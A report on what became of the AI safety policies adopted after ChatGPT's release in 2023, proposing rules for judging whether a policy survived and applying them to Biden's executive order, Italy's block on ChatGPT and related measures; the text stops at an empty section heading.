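# What became of the AI safety policies of 2023: which lasted, which were reversed, and why

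## What was adopted in 2023, and why it is called a surprise window

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that can write almost any kind of text on request. Over the next thirteen months, governments and AI companies issued orders, promises and declarations and created new institutions, all meant to make advanced AI safer. As of December 2026, some of these are in force and others are gone. The ones that are gone may have failed because they were made in haste, or because policies of their kind tend to be short-lived. Anyone who wants the next safety policy to last needs to know which explanation is right.

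### What the public saw

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public for free on 30 November 2022. According to Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, more than a million people tried it within five days; Facebook took ten months to reach a million. It grew quickly over the next two months, but estimates of its users at the end of January differ. The best-known figure is 100 million a month, which Hu (2023), in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, attributed to UBS analysts who relied on outside estimates of web traffic. Willison (2023), in *19th February 2023*, put more trust in a press figure of just over 30 million, which came from two people with knowledge of the numbers.

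GPT-4, a more capable model, followed on 14 March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared it with GPT-3.5, the model family behind ChatGPT, on exams written for people. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, against 213 for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI described as a move from the bottom tenth of test takers to the top tenth. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the score rose from 70.0% to 86.4%. But GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on the writing part of the Graduate Record Examination and stayed below the 5th percentile in competitive programming.

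The bar exam result drew the most publicity, and OpenAI had overstated it. According to *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance*, the claim that GPT-4 scored in the top tenth holds only for the February sittings, where most candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July. GPT-4 scores near the 62nd percentile of first-time takers and a little below the middle of those who passed. By the same method, GPT-3.5 scores near the 2nd percentile of first-time takers, so GPT-4 was still a large improvement.

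### What the open letters asked for

Eight days after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published the first of two widely read appeals. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which had 31,810 signatures by the count on its page, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for a pause that outsiders could verify and that included every key developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. It also called for lasting measures: regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI output, outside audits, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

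No government ordered the pause the letter asked for, and the leading labs kept training models. The letter's other proposals did better. Four months later, companies promised watermarking and outside testing, and in October President Biden required developers to report very large training runs. This overlap is weak evidence that the letter led to these measures, because technology executives were also calling for regulation at the time.

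The second appeal, on 30 May, was a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). It asked for no particular policy. Its weight came from its signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader from Meta signed. Within two months, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind's parent, Google, were making safety commitments at the White House.

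### The measures

Two terms recur in what governments and companies then adopted. A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the most capable of its time, so GPT-4 was one in 2023 but no longer is. British officials called roughly this class "frontier AI", and the G7 called it "the most advanced AI systems". Biden's order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covers what it calls a "dual-use foundation model". This is a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that is good, or could easily become good, at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against such use.

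*Pre-release testing* means that a government or an outside body examines a model before the public can use it. A company's own checks do not count.

| Date in 2023 | Measure | Kind of instrument | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 July (in force 15 August) | China's interim measures on generative AI services | Agency rule | The issuing agencies, or the State Council above them |
| 21 July | White House commitments, first seven companies | Voluntary commitment | Each company, for itself |
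| 12 September | White House commitments, eight more companies | Voluntary commitment | Each company, for itself |
| 30 October | US Executive Order 14110 | Executive order | Any later president |
| 30 October | G7 Hiroshima Process code of conduct | Voluntary code written by governments | The G7 governments; any company, by ignoring it |
| 1 November | Bletchley Declaration | Summit declaration | Each signing government, for itself |
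| 1 November | US AI Safety Institute | Government body without its own statute | The administration of the day |
| 2 November | Bletchley statement on testing | Summit declaration, with companies | Each government or company, for itself |
| 2 November | UK AI Safety Institute | Government body without its own statute | The ministers of the day |
| 8 December | Political agreement on the EU AI Act | Statute in the making | The EU's legislature |

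The July commitments came from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. O'Brien and Miller (2023) reported in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* that the companies promised security testing, partly by independent experts, and ways to report vulnerabilities and mark AI-made images. The commitments did not specify who would audit any of this. In September the White House added Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability, and called the promises a "bridge to government action".

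China moved from promises to binding rules sooner than the United States did. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies issued rules for companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public.

Biden's order was the broadest of the American measures. *By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), counted 150 requirements in it, with lead responsibility spread over more than 50 federal bodies. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, issued a code for developers on the same day as the order. The European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) describes the code as voluntary guidance and a "living document", which each jurisdiction may apply in its own way.

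Two days later Britain opened the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries, including the United States and China, had agreed a declaration together with the European Union. They acknowledged a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", as quoted in ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval*. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* also places a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing, on the developers of frontier systems.

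A separate statement on testing followed on the second day, and China was not a party to it. The UK government's policy paper (2023) lists ten governments, the EU and ten companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately. In a press release, the UK government described the statement as a plan to test models before and after release, with a role for governments where national security is at stake.

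The two safety institutes date from the same days. According to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the American institute was to turn an existing federal framework for managing AI risk into practical guidance that agencies could build rules on, while the British one was to examine and test new models itself.

### Who can undo what

An executive order is a written instruction from the US president to the federal government. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on powers that Congress has delegated. Within those limits, a president can act without waiting for Congress to pass a bill or for an agency to write a rule, but the next president can cancel the order by issuing another. *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (Congressional Research Service, 2024)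 describes a policy that was reversed three times. In 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed him in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in 2009.

An order can also remain in force and achieve little, as Obama's order to close the Guantánamo Bay prison did. Revoking an order does not automatically undo what agencies have done under it. After President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, he signed another directing officials to review every policy, regulation and other action taken under Biden's (Federal Register, 2025).

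An agency rule is a binding regulation that a ministry or regulator issues under powers it already has. In the United States, an agency normally has to publish a proposal and take comments before making or repealing a rule. Chinese agencies can replace their rules without going to the legislature, although they too published a draft for comment in April 2023.

Statutes are the slowest instrument to create and to remove, since only a legislature can repeal one and only a court can strike one down. To pass or repeal an EU law, the European Commission must make a proposal, and the European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit, must then agree to it. Negotiators settled the substance of the AI Act in December 2023, but it was not yet a statute because the formal votes came in 2024.

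A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company can stop keeping without asking or telling anyone. James Steyer, head of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, warned in July 2023 that many technology companies had not kept such pledges before. The White House meant the commitments as a stopgap until Congress legislated, which makes their later history harder to interpret. A commitment may have ended because a law replaced it, as intended, or because the company quietly dropped it.

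A summit declaration records what governments are willing to say together, but it creates no legal duty, and a new government can lose interest. CSIS wrote that leading labs had committed to having the British institute test their next models before deployment, but in the Bletchley statement on testing, governments and companies only "recognised the importance" of collaborating on such tests, which is much easier to live up to. The two institutes fell between a pledge and a law. They had staff and tasks, but no legislature had created them, so the officials who set them up, or their successors, could rename, redirect or close them.

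Of the ten entries in the table, only the EU's needs a legislature to undo it. That alone is reason to expect losses, with or without a surprise. Researchers at Stanford HAI found at the time that 72% of the requirements in Biden's order had fixed deadlines, and that 94% of those deadlines fell within a year. They thought much of the work might already have been under way, but they also suspected a push to finish before a new president could revoke the order.

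### The dates, and the rule for inclusion

The *surprise window* is the period from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 to 31 December 2023, when AI seemed to leap ahead and officials quickly made policy in response. The term is related to "policy window", which political scientists use for a brief period when a problem, a ready proposal and the political mood align. In this report, "surprise window" refers only to the dates and doesn't imply any reason why a measure later lasted or failed.

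Officials seem to have been reacting to the pace of events. Biden wrote in his order that the speed of AI progress "compels the United States to lead", and gave the subject his administration's "highest urgency". The G7 presented its code as a response to "recent developments in advanced AI systems".

Starting the window at GPT-4's release in March 2023 instead would not change the table, because its earliest entry is from July. The end date is easier to dispute. A year is a short time for a legislature to pass a law, and the window excludes laws that the same shock prompted but that passed in 2024 or later. It therefore over-represents instruments that can be issued in a few months, most of which can also be cancelled in a day. Any comparison with ordinary policies has to allow for that. A later cut-off would include more laws, but also more measures from policymakers who had had time to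 get used to chatbots.

A *measure* is a single adopted policy, whether an order, an institute, a promise, a declaration or a law. It qualifies if it is aimed at risks from advanced AI and was adopted or decisively reshaped inside the window. The EU's AI Act qualifies because it was reshaped. The Commission proposed it in April 2021 as a law about risky uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and negotiators added duties for the makers of general-purpose models after ChatGPT came out.

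Some similar measures from 2023 do not qualify. The US standards agency NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, but the framework covers every kind of AI, and NIST had drafted most of it before ChatGPT's release. The White House's AI Cyber Challenge of August 2023 was a competition to protect software with AI, so it was more about using AI than about its dangers.

China's rules are on the list because they govern the same class of system and require some providers to undergo a security assessment. But much of their text concerns content that the state does not want people to see, which is quite different from what concerned the Bletchley governments, and a stricter reading of the second condition would exclude them.

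### Surprise without a jump in capability

AI can surprise the public without a jump in what it can do, as ChatGPT did in November 2022. OpenAI (2022) built ChatGPT from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training early that year. It used the same methods as for InstructGPT, an earlier model, with slight differences in how it collected data. The new part was a free chat window that anyone could open.

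OpenAI's staff misjudged the reaction to the model more than the model itself. Kahn reported that early testers had been lukewarm. Chief executive Sam Altman said he had expected about a tenth of the hype. Futurism quoted Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at the company, as saying that "we work on these models so much, we forget how surprising they can ..." to outsiders.

GPT-4 was a real advance, but OpenAI had predicted part of it. The company fitted a curve, L(C) = aC^b + c, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. C is the computation used in training, L is the model's error in predicting text, and c is the error that no amount of computation removes. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final error. A similar method, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation, predicted its success rate on a set of programming problems. Other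 abilities were harder to predict. GPT-4 reversed the trend on one reasoning task where larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones.

An official who discovered language models through ChatGPT in December 2022 was thus reacting to a model that had existed for most of a year, and to how quickly the public adopted it. Whether alarm came from AI's new visibility or from its capabilities affected how long support for the resulting policies could last. Alarm at visibility could fade as people got used to AI, even if the systems didn't change, but alarm at capability had no such reason to fade because later models could do more. Surveys of AI researchers from before and after ChatGPT give some idea of how much experts also had to revise their beliefs.

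## How to decide whether a policy survived

Two careful people can agree on all the facts about the 2023 measures and still disagree about which ones lasted. One may look at whether an order or law is still in force, and the other at whether people still do what it got them to do. It helps to settle the rules before looking at the cases, because someone who decides case by case can always find a reading that suits the conclusion they want.

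### What to count

A *provision* is one separable duty or power inside a measure, such as the duty in Biden's order to report very large training runs. A *function* is what a provision does in practice, whatever it is called. One function is giving a government access to a model before release, which either a law or a voluntary agreement could do.

Whether a policy survived can depend on whether we count whole measures, individual provisions or functions. If we count measures, Biden's order is a single loss, because Trump revoked it. If we count provisions, the order is 150 requirements, and any agency that had already published its required report or guideline by then had met that requirement. If we count functions, the answer depends on what replaced the order. A government might lose the legal right to demand test results but still receive them from companies voluntarily.

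Each unit has a weakness. Counting measures gives a short declaration the same weight as a long statute. Counting provisions favors long documents, so Biden's order alone would outweigh the other nine entries in the table of measures. Counting functions encourages wishful thinking, because a function described loosely enough ("the government pays attention to AI risk") will almost always count as having survived.

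A reasonable compromise is to give each measure one verdict and list its provisions separately where they fared differently. A measure's function matters mainly when looking for a successor, and it should then be described narrowly, in terms of who gets what from whom, when, and whether the party providing it can refuse.

### The possible outcomes

| Outcome | When it applies | Imaginary example: an office that tests AI models |
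|---|---|---|
| Kept | The measure is still in force or in use, with the same main duties | The office still tests models |
| Renamed | It continues under another name, with or without a change of task | The office gets a new name |
| Diluted | It is still in place but narrower, weaker, later or less well funded than at adoption | The office loses half its budget |
| Revoked | Someone with the authority to do so has formally cancelled it | A minister closes the office |
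| Left unimplemented | Its makers announced or proposed it but never put it into effect | The minister announces the office but hires nobody |
| Completed | It was a one-off task that someone finished, so later cancellation did not undo it | The office had to write one testing guide, and published it |
| Functional successor | A later measure performs the function of one that ended | The office closes and the army starts testing the same models |

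Some of these codes can apply together. "Renamed" describes only the label, so it always needs a second code for whether the work continued. "Functional successor" applies to the later measure; the earlier one is still coded as revoked. Annulment by a court counts as revocation because the court has the authority to cancel the decision.

The baseline for calling a policy "diluted" should be its text as adopted, not what people hoped for at the time. Measured against those hopes, the Bletchley statement on testing was diluted on the day it came out. A duty that starts in the future counts as kept while its start date stands, and as diluted if legislators postpone it.

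### Five checks

An auditor can put the same five questions to every measure.

1. Legal force: does the text still bind anyone? The official gazette and any court judgments settle this. For a voluntary promise, the nearest equivalent is the company's current policy set against an archived copy from 2023.
2. Written task: do the duties on paper match the original ones? The founding document and the current mandate, read side by side, answer this. A press release about the mandate does not.
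3. Money and staff: can anyone do the work? Accounts and headcounts are good evidence. Announced budgets are weaker, because governments don't always spend them.
4. Actual use: has anyone exercised the power or done the task recently? Test reports, decisions and fines show that they have. A lack of fines is ambiguous, as it may mean that everyone obeyed or that nobody looked.
5. Compliance: do the people under the duty carry it out? Outside audits and regulators' findings carry the most weight, and a company's own statement the least.

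A measure that fails the first check is revoked. One that passes it but fails the second or third is usually diluted, and one that nobody ever used is left unimplemented, even if its legal basis is sound. If companies ignore a rule that is fully in force, the rule has survived but isn't working. When the evidence is secret, as pre-release test results often are, the entry should be "unknown".

Whether a policy survived also depends on the date, so this report assesses each one at three points: the end of January 2025, the end of 2025, and early December 2026. Using several dates helps distinguish policies that ended abruptly from those that weakened gradually. The first date falls just after the change of president in Washington and shows which policies were cancelled quickly. By the second, officials had had most of a year to decide what to do with the policies they inherited. The third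 shows the current position.

### Change without repeal

The last three checks are there because a policy can change a great deal while its text stays the same. *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker 2004) argues that most American social programmes had resisted cuts but protected people less well than before, because jobs, families and employers' benefits had changed and Congress had not updated the programmes to match. Political scientists use the term *drift* for a change in a rule's effect that happens because the rule isn't updated as circumstances change. Before Hacker's paper, most researchers had concluded that welfare states were remarkably stable, since politicians who tried to cut the big programmes mostly failed.

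AI policy is very prone to drift because the technology changes so fast. A *compute threshold*, for example, is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. The duty will miss dangerous models if developers learn to build equally dangerous ones with less computation, and it will start to apply to systems that nobody was worried about if ordinary models grow. Either way, the text passes the first two checks, and the problem appears only when someone looks at which models the rule now covers.

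*A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen, 2012) describes three kinds of change besides drift. In *layering*, lawmakers keep the old rule but add new ones, such as an exemption, that change how it works. In *conversion*, the rule stays but the people in charge use it for a different purpose, as when ministers tell a safety office to promote the industry. In *displacement*, new rules replace the old ones.

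Mahoney and Thelen also proposed that the kind of change depends on whether defenders of the old rule can veto changes to it, and on how much room the rule leaves for interpretation.

| | Rule leaves little discretion | Rule leaves much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders have strong vetoes | Layering | Drift |
| Defenders have weak vetoes | Displacement | Conversion |

Most of the 2023 measures are easy to undo, so they belong in the bottom row. For these, the theory predicts displacement of precise duties, such as the reporting rule in Biden's order, and conversion of bodies with a loose mandate, such as the safety institutes. The EU's AI Act belongs in the top row, where the theory predicts layering or drift.

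In the audit, displacement counts as revocation, sometimes with a functional successor, and conversion usually counts as dilution. Layering and drift are the easiest to miss, and they count as dilution once they remove a substantial part of what the measure originally covered.

### A hard case: Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023. The block is a good test of the rules because it is unusually well documented and people still disagree about whether it worked. It is not one of the ten measures, because it enforced an existing privacy law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), against one company.

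The case began when a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats on 20 March 2023. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), its final decision, OpenAI confirmed that the bug could also have exposed names, email addresses and partial card details. The regulator opened an inquiry and soon suspected that OpenAI had not properly told people it was collecting their data and had no legal basis for training models on it. It also suspected that ChatGPT produced false information about real people, and that OpenAI did not check users' ages, although the service was for people over 13.

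On 30 March the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order for OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The company responded by blocking Italian users, as the European Audiovisual Observatory recorded.

OpenAI asked the regulator to revoke the order. The regulator agreed only to suspend it, on conditions set out in the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). Seven of the nine were due by 30 April. OpenAI had to:

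- publish a notice explaining how it trained its models on personal data
- show that notice to users before they signed up
- let anyone, including people who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data
- let people correct false statements about themselves, or have the data erased if correction was technically impossible
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training
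- give users an easy way to keep their own data out of training
- ask users their age

The other two were a plan for real age verification, due by 31 May, and a public information campaign in the Italian media, due by 15 May.

ChatGPT returned on 28 April, and OpenAI told Fortune (2023) that it had fulfilled the conditions. But in its letter to the regulator that day, OpenAI wrote that it was still researching how to correct false statements, which one of the conditions covered. For the time being, people could send in requests by email or through a form.

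The inquiry continued, and in November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.6% of the company's 2023 revenue. It attributed €9 million to the missing legal basis, poor transparency and lack of age checks. Another €5.68 million was for the information campaign, which the Garante said OpenAI had not carried out properly, and €320,000 was for OpenAI's failure to report the data breach to the regulator. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a new six-month campaign.

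OpenAI challenged the decision in Rome's civil court (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The court suspended the fine in March 2025 in return for a guarantee covering the full amount, then annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 because Italy's regulator, the Garante, lacked jurisdiction. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in an EU country answers mainly to that country's regulator. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, after the Garante had opened formal proceedings but before it reached a decision. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that were already over, but the court held that the entire case should have moved to Ireland. It did not consider OpenAI's nine other objections, so it never ruled on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

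Lawyers disagree about what happens next. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), presumes that the Irish regulator will take up the allegations. A legal commentary, *Establish, Then Escape?*, doubts that Ireland has power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an office there, in which case nobody could punish that conduct. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) lists no appeal.

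It is fair to code all this as "reversed", since the block lasted four weeks and the fine is void. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) points out that the fine was the only final decision by any European regulator on ChatGPT's launch period, so its annulment leaves none.

One can also fairly code the block as "succeeded". The same article credits it with a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age check, all within weeks. The Garante likewise wrote that the infringement ended because of its intervention. A regulator has an interest in saying so, but the dates support it, and OpenAI had to make the changes to return to Italy. The article also claims that regulators' pressure helped bring OpenAI to set up in Europe. That is less convincing for the block, because OpenAI told the court that it had founded its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023,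 six days before the emergency order.

The code "reversed" describes the legal instruments, while "succeeded" describes what the block got OpenAI to do. Under the rules above, the block is coded "completed" because it was designed to be temporary and ended once the regulator had most of what it demanded. The fine is coded "kept" in January 2025, "diluted" at the end of 2025, when the court had suspended payment, and "revoked" by December 2026.

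### Three common errors

People often mistake a renaming for an abolition. When they do, their accounts typically give the date the name disappeared but leave out the staff, budget and current work. The US AI Safety Institute, which has changed its name, is easy to misjudge in this way. It is also a mistake to assume that the same people in the same building must be doing the same job. The only way to tell is to check the institution's written task and how it is actually used.

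Another error is to count every provision of a revoked policy as a loss, even when the work it required was already finished. A list that tracks each requirement, such as Stanford's tracker of Biden's order, is more useful here than the date of revocation. In Italy, the annulment of OpenAI's fine did not undo the changes the company had made to ChatGPT three years earlier.

The third error is to accept a claim of completion from whoever had to do the work. On 15 May 2023, the day of the deadline, OpenAI told the Garante that it had carried out the information campaign. It listed a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, paid notices in two newspapers, a page on its own website and a video that it had only started to make. The order had also called for radio and television, and for content agreed with the regulator in advance. The Garante objected three days later, and more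 than a third of the eventual fine was for the campaign. The court never ruled on that part of the case, so the claim is still in dispute. An official who reports that a department has met all its deadlines is in much the same position, and the report can be checked by asking for the published guide, the signed agreement or the list of people hired.

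## Checking the US executive order of October 2023

President Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The verdict on the order as a whole is therefore "revoked" at all three audit dates. But the order mostly assigned tasks to federal officials, who had finished many of them before the revocation, so its effect varies by task.

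### What Stanford could confirm

The best record of that work is Stanford HAI's tracker, which lists the order's 150 requirements with the agency responsible for each, its deadline and any public sign of progress. The number is partly a matter of judgment, and GAO, which audits the government for Congress, counts "over 100" in the same text. The requirements also differ greatly in size. The Treasury had to publish a report on AI and cybersecurity in finance, while the Commerce Department had to set up compulsory reporting for AI developers. Stanford HAI found that the largest group, 21 requirements, was about hiring AI experts into government, while 23 dealt with safety testing, critical infrastructure and weapons. The share of requirements completed therefore measures the agencies' activity but not its effect on AI safety.

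The Stanford researchers checked the White House's own progress reports. They marked a requirement "implemented" only if they found public evidence, apart from the White House's fact sheet, that it had been fully implemented. If the work was partial, or had to continue indefinitely, they marked it "in progress".

MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that after 90 days agencies told the White House they had finished everything due by then. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) covers the 21 requirements with deadlines in that period. It confirmed that 11 were complete and eight were under way, and found no conclusive evidence for the other two. The confirmed success rate was therefore 52%, or 90% if unfinished work counts, compared with the White House's figure of 100%. At 180 days, Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* confirmed 49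 of 69 requirements, or 71%.

A requirement may have been met even if the researchers couldn't confirm it. The Department of Homeland Security kept quiet about agencies' assessments of AI risks to power grids and other critical infrastructure, and the researchers accepted that even a list of late agencies could show an attacker where to look. They were more critical of the Department of Transportation, because they could find mention of its new AI working group only in the White House's own fact sheet. Still, they thought the reporting was much better than under earlier AI orders.

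Stanford last updated the tracker's status column on 18 June 2024, seven months before the revocation, and later added a notice that it would make no more updates. Many deadlines fell on 26 July 2024, so the main technical guidance, which the tracker lists as "in progress", wasn't yet due at the last update. The 49 confirmed requirements are therefore a minimum, and the other 101 were not necessarily failures.

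A requirement could also be "implemented" without creating a binding rule. Biden told Commerce to propose rules for cloud companies, and Commerce published its proposal on 29 January 2024. The researchers therefore correctly marked both of the relevant requirements as implemented, even though proposed rules aren't binding.

### The duty to report large training runs

The strongest provision in the order applied to companies. Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950 that gives presidents powers over industry for the sake of national defense, including the power to demand information. He told Commerce to use the law to make developers of dual-use foundation models report on:

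- any training under way or planned, and how they protected it from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how they protected those
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and what the company had done about them

Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report where it was and how powerful it was.

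Until the standards agency NIST had written guidance on testing, the provision required a company to report the results of any tests it had run on biological weapons, hacking, influence over events and self-replication. It did not require the company to run such tests, and it gave Commerce no power to stop a release.

The Commerce Department was to decide which models the duty covered. In the meantime, Biden set a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute, where an operation is a single calculation such as a multiplication. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

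A real model gives an idea of the size of 10^26. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word, in its training data. Meta reported that its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters and that it had trained the model on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations,

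or 38% of the threshold. To cross it with a model of that size, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens. Nine months after Biden signed the order, then, one of the largest models with published training figures was still well below the line. The duty was aimed mainly at the next generation of models, which explains why it also covered companies that merely intended to build one.

The threshold for clusters was 10^20 operations per second, roughly the theoretical maximum of 50,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, depending on the numerical precision. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under 12 days. Actual training reaches perhaps 40% of full speed, so about a month is more realistic. Officials would thus have learned from the cluster reports who could train a reportable model within weeks, including anyone who had not said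 they would.

In January 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that her department was surveying companies under the Defense Production Act, and the White House declared the requirement met. But Commerce did not disclose which companies had to answer or what they had sent. Stanford HAI marked the requirement "in progress", partly because companies, lobbyists and members of Congress were resisting it.

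In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule to replace these surveys with regular quarterly reports. It had not issued a final version when Trump revoked the order, so the rule counts as left unimplemented. The reporting duty counts as revoked, although the Defense Production Act is still law and a future administration could use it to ask the same questions.

### The proposed rule for cloud companies

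Developers can rent a cluster instead of owning one, so Biden also wanted American cloud companies to tell Commerce when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Their foreign resellers would have to check customers' identities and record their names, addresses, means of payment and the IP addresses they logged in from. The legal basis for these rules was a different law, which gives presidents economic powers in a declared national emergency.

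Commerce put both parts into its January 2024 proposal, three months before the identity checks were due. It then had almost a year under Biden to finish the rule but did not, and this slow rulemaking did as much damage as the change of president. The revocation can't fully explain what followed either, because Biden's order built on Executive Order 13984, which Trump had signed on 19 January 2021 to deal with foreign hackers who rent American servers. Trump did not revoke that earlier order in January 2025, so Commerce still had a presidential instruction to require at least the identity checks.

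### The revocation and the review

Trump cancelled the AI order as part of a long list of orders, where it appears between one on Covid vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank (Federal Register, 2025). The opening section contains complaints about diversity programs, open borders and "climate extremism" but does not mention AI, so it doesn't explain why he cancelled this particular order.

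Trump gave an explanation three days later in Executive Order 14179, which described existing AI policies as barriers to innovation and made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The Federal Register text also sets out a review of agencies' work under Biden's order. The president's science adviser, his adviser on AI and crypto, and his national security adviser had to identify any action that conflicted with the new policy or might hinder it. The agency concerned then had to suspend, revise or rescind that action where the law allowed, and grant exemptions until it could do so.

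Officials were to judge each measure by whether it obstructed US dominance in AI, so voluntary guidance was likely to pass and a duty on developers was not. Trump did not require the officials to publish their findings, which makes their review much harder to audit than the 2023 order.

He also gave his advisers 180 days to produce an AI action plan, which came out in July 2025. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency management, had 60 days to revise two memos on how the government uses and buys AI.

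### What outlived the order

OMB issued its main guidance for federal agencies, memo M-24-10, in March 2024. It applied to AI that affects people's safety or rights, such as software that helps decide who gets a benefit. Agencies had to test such systems, assess their impact and monitor them, and stop using any that did not comply by December 2024.

OMB replaced it with M-25-21 on 3 April 2025, ten days late. The new memo merges the two categories into one, "high-impact" AI, and gives agencies another year to comply. It still requires testing before use, impact assessments, monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. But it drops the separate duties to look for and reduce discrimination, to notify people when AI has contributed to a decision against them, and to let people opt out in favor of a human where practicable.

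Stanford HAI's overview correctly describes M-24-10 as rescinded, but most of what the memo set up is still in place. A likely reason is that laws Congress passed in 2020 and 2022 call for OMB guidance on agencies' use of AI, so Trump's officials could rewrite the memo much more easily than they could do without one.

**Chief AI officers.** Biden's order and the memo required each agency to name an official responsible for AI, and M-25-21 keeps the post. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) found that 80 of 266 agencies had publicly named their officer as of October 2024. Among large agencies, 94% had done so.

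These posts cost agencies little to keep. The same researchers found that 89% of the officers already had another senior job, such as chief information officer, and that only one agency had appointed someone from outside government. Excluding the Pentagon, agencies that asked Congress to fund the office requested $270,000 on average. The survival of the posts is therefore weak evidence that anyone is doing the work. The plans that agencies had to publish are slightly better evidence. Of the 42 agencies that filed one, 37 mentioned an internal body to govern AI, but only nine explained in any detail how their safeguards for generative AI worked.

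**NIST's guides.** Biden asked NIST for two companion documents, one on managing the risks of generative AI and one on developing it securely. NIST published drafts in April 2024 and final versions on 26 July 2024, the day they were due, so these count as completed. The guides were always voluntary, so the revocation did not change their legal force. But the 2025 action plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the older risk framework behind the first guide.

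Several one-off reports belong in the same group. The Treasury published its study of AI and cybersecurity in finance a day before the deadline. The Department of Homeland Security issued safety guidelines for critical infrastructure and sent the president a report on whether AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

**DNA-synthesis screening.** Laboratories can order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers, and someone with bad intentions could order part of a dangerous virus. In April 2024, the White House science office published a framework under which suppliers check the sequence and the customer. The framework did not bind suppliers directly, but under Biden's order, scientists with federal grants would have to buy from suppliers that followed it as a condition of their funding.

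In May 2025 Trump told the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. He wanted the new version to be easier to verify and enforce, and did not object to screening itself. But the deadline passed in August without a replacement, leaving suppliers with a text that the government had promised to change. Under this audit's rules, such a delay counts as dilution even when the stated aim is to strengthen the policy.

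The National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 partners outside government. It gives academics access to computing power and data that only large companies could otherwise afford. Trump's action plan backed the project, and in 2025 the foundation invited bids to run a permanent operating center for it. This part of Biden's order fit easily with Trump's goal of American dominance in AI because it helped American researchers and restricted nobody.

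By the end of 2025, the parts still in place were finished documents and programs that the new administration also wanted. The provisions requiring companies to give the government information were all gone or had never taken effect. Officials may not have singled them out for removal, because compulsory duties take longer to set up than reports take to write, and so were the parts most likely to be unfinished when Biden left office.

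### The order of June 2026

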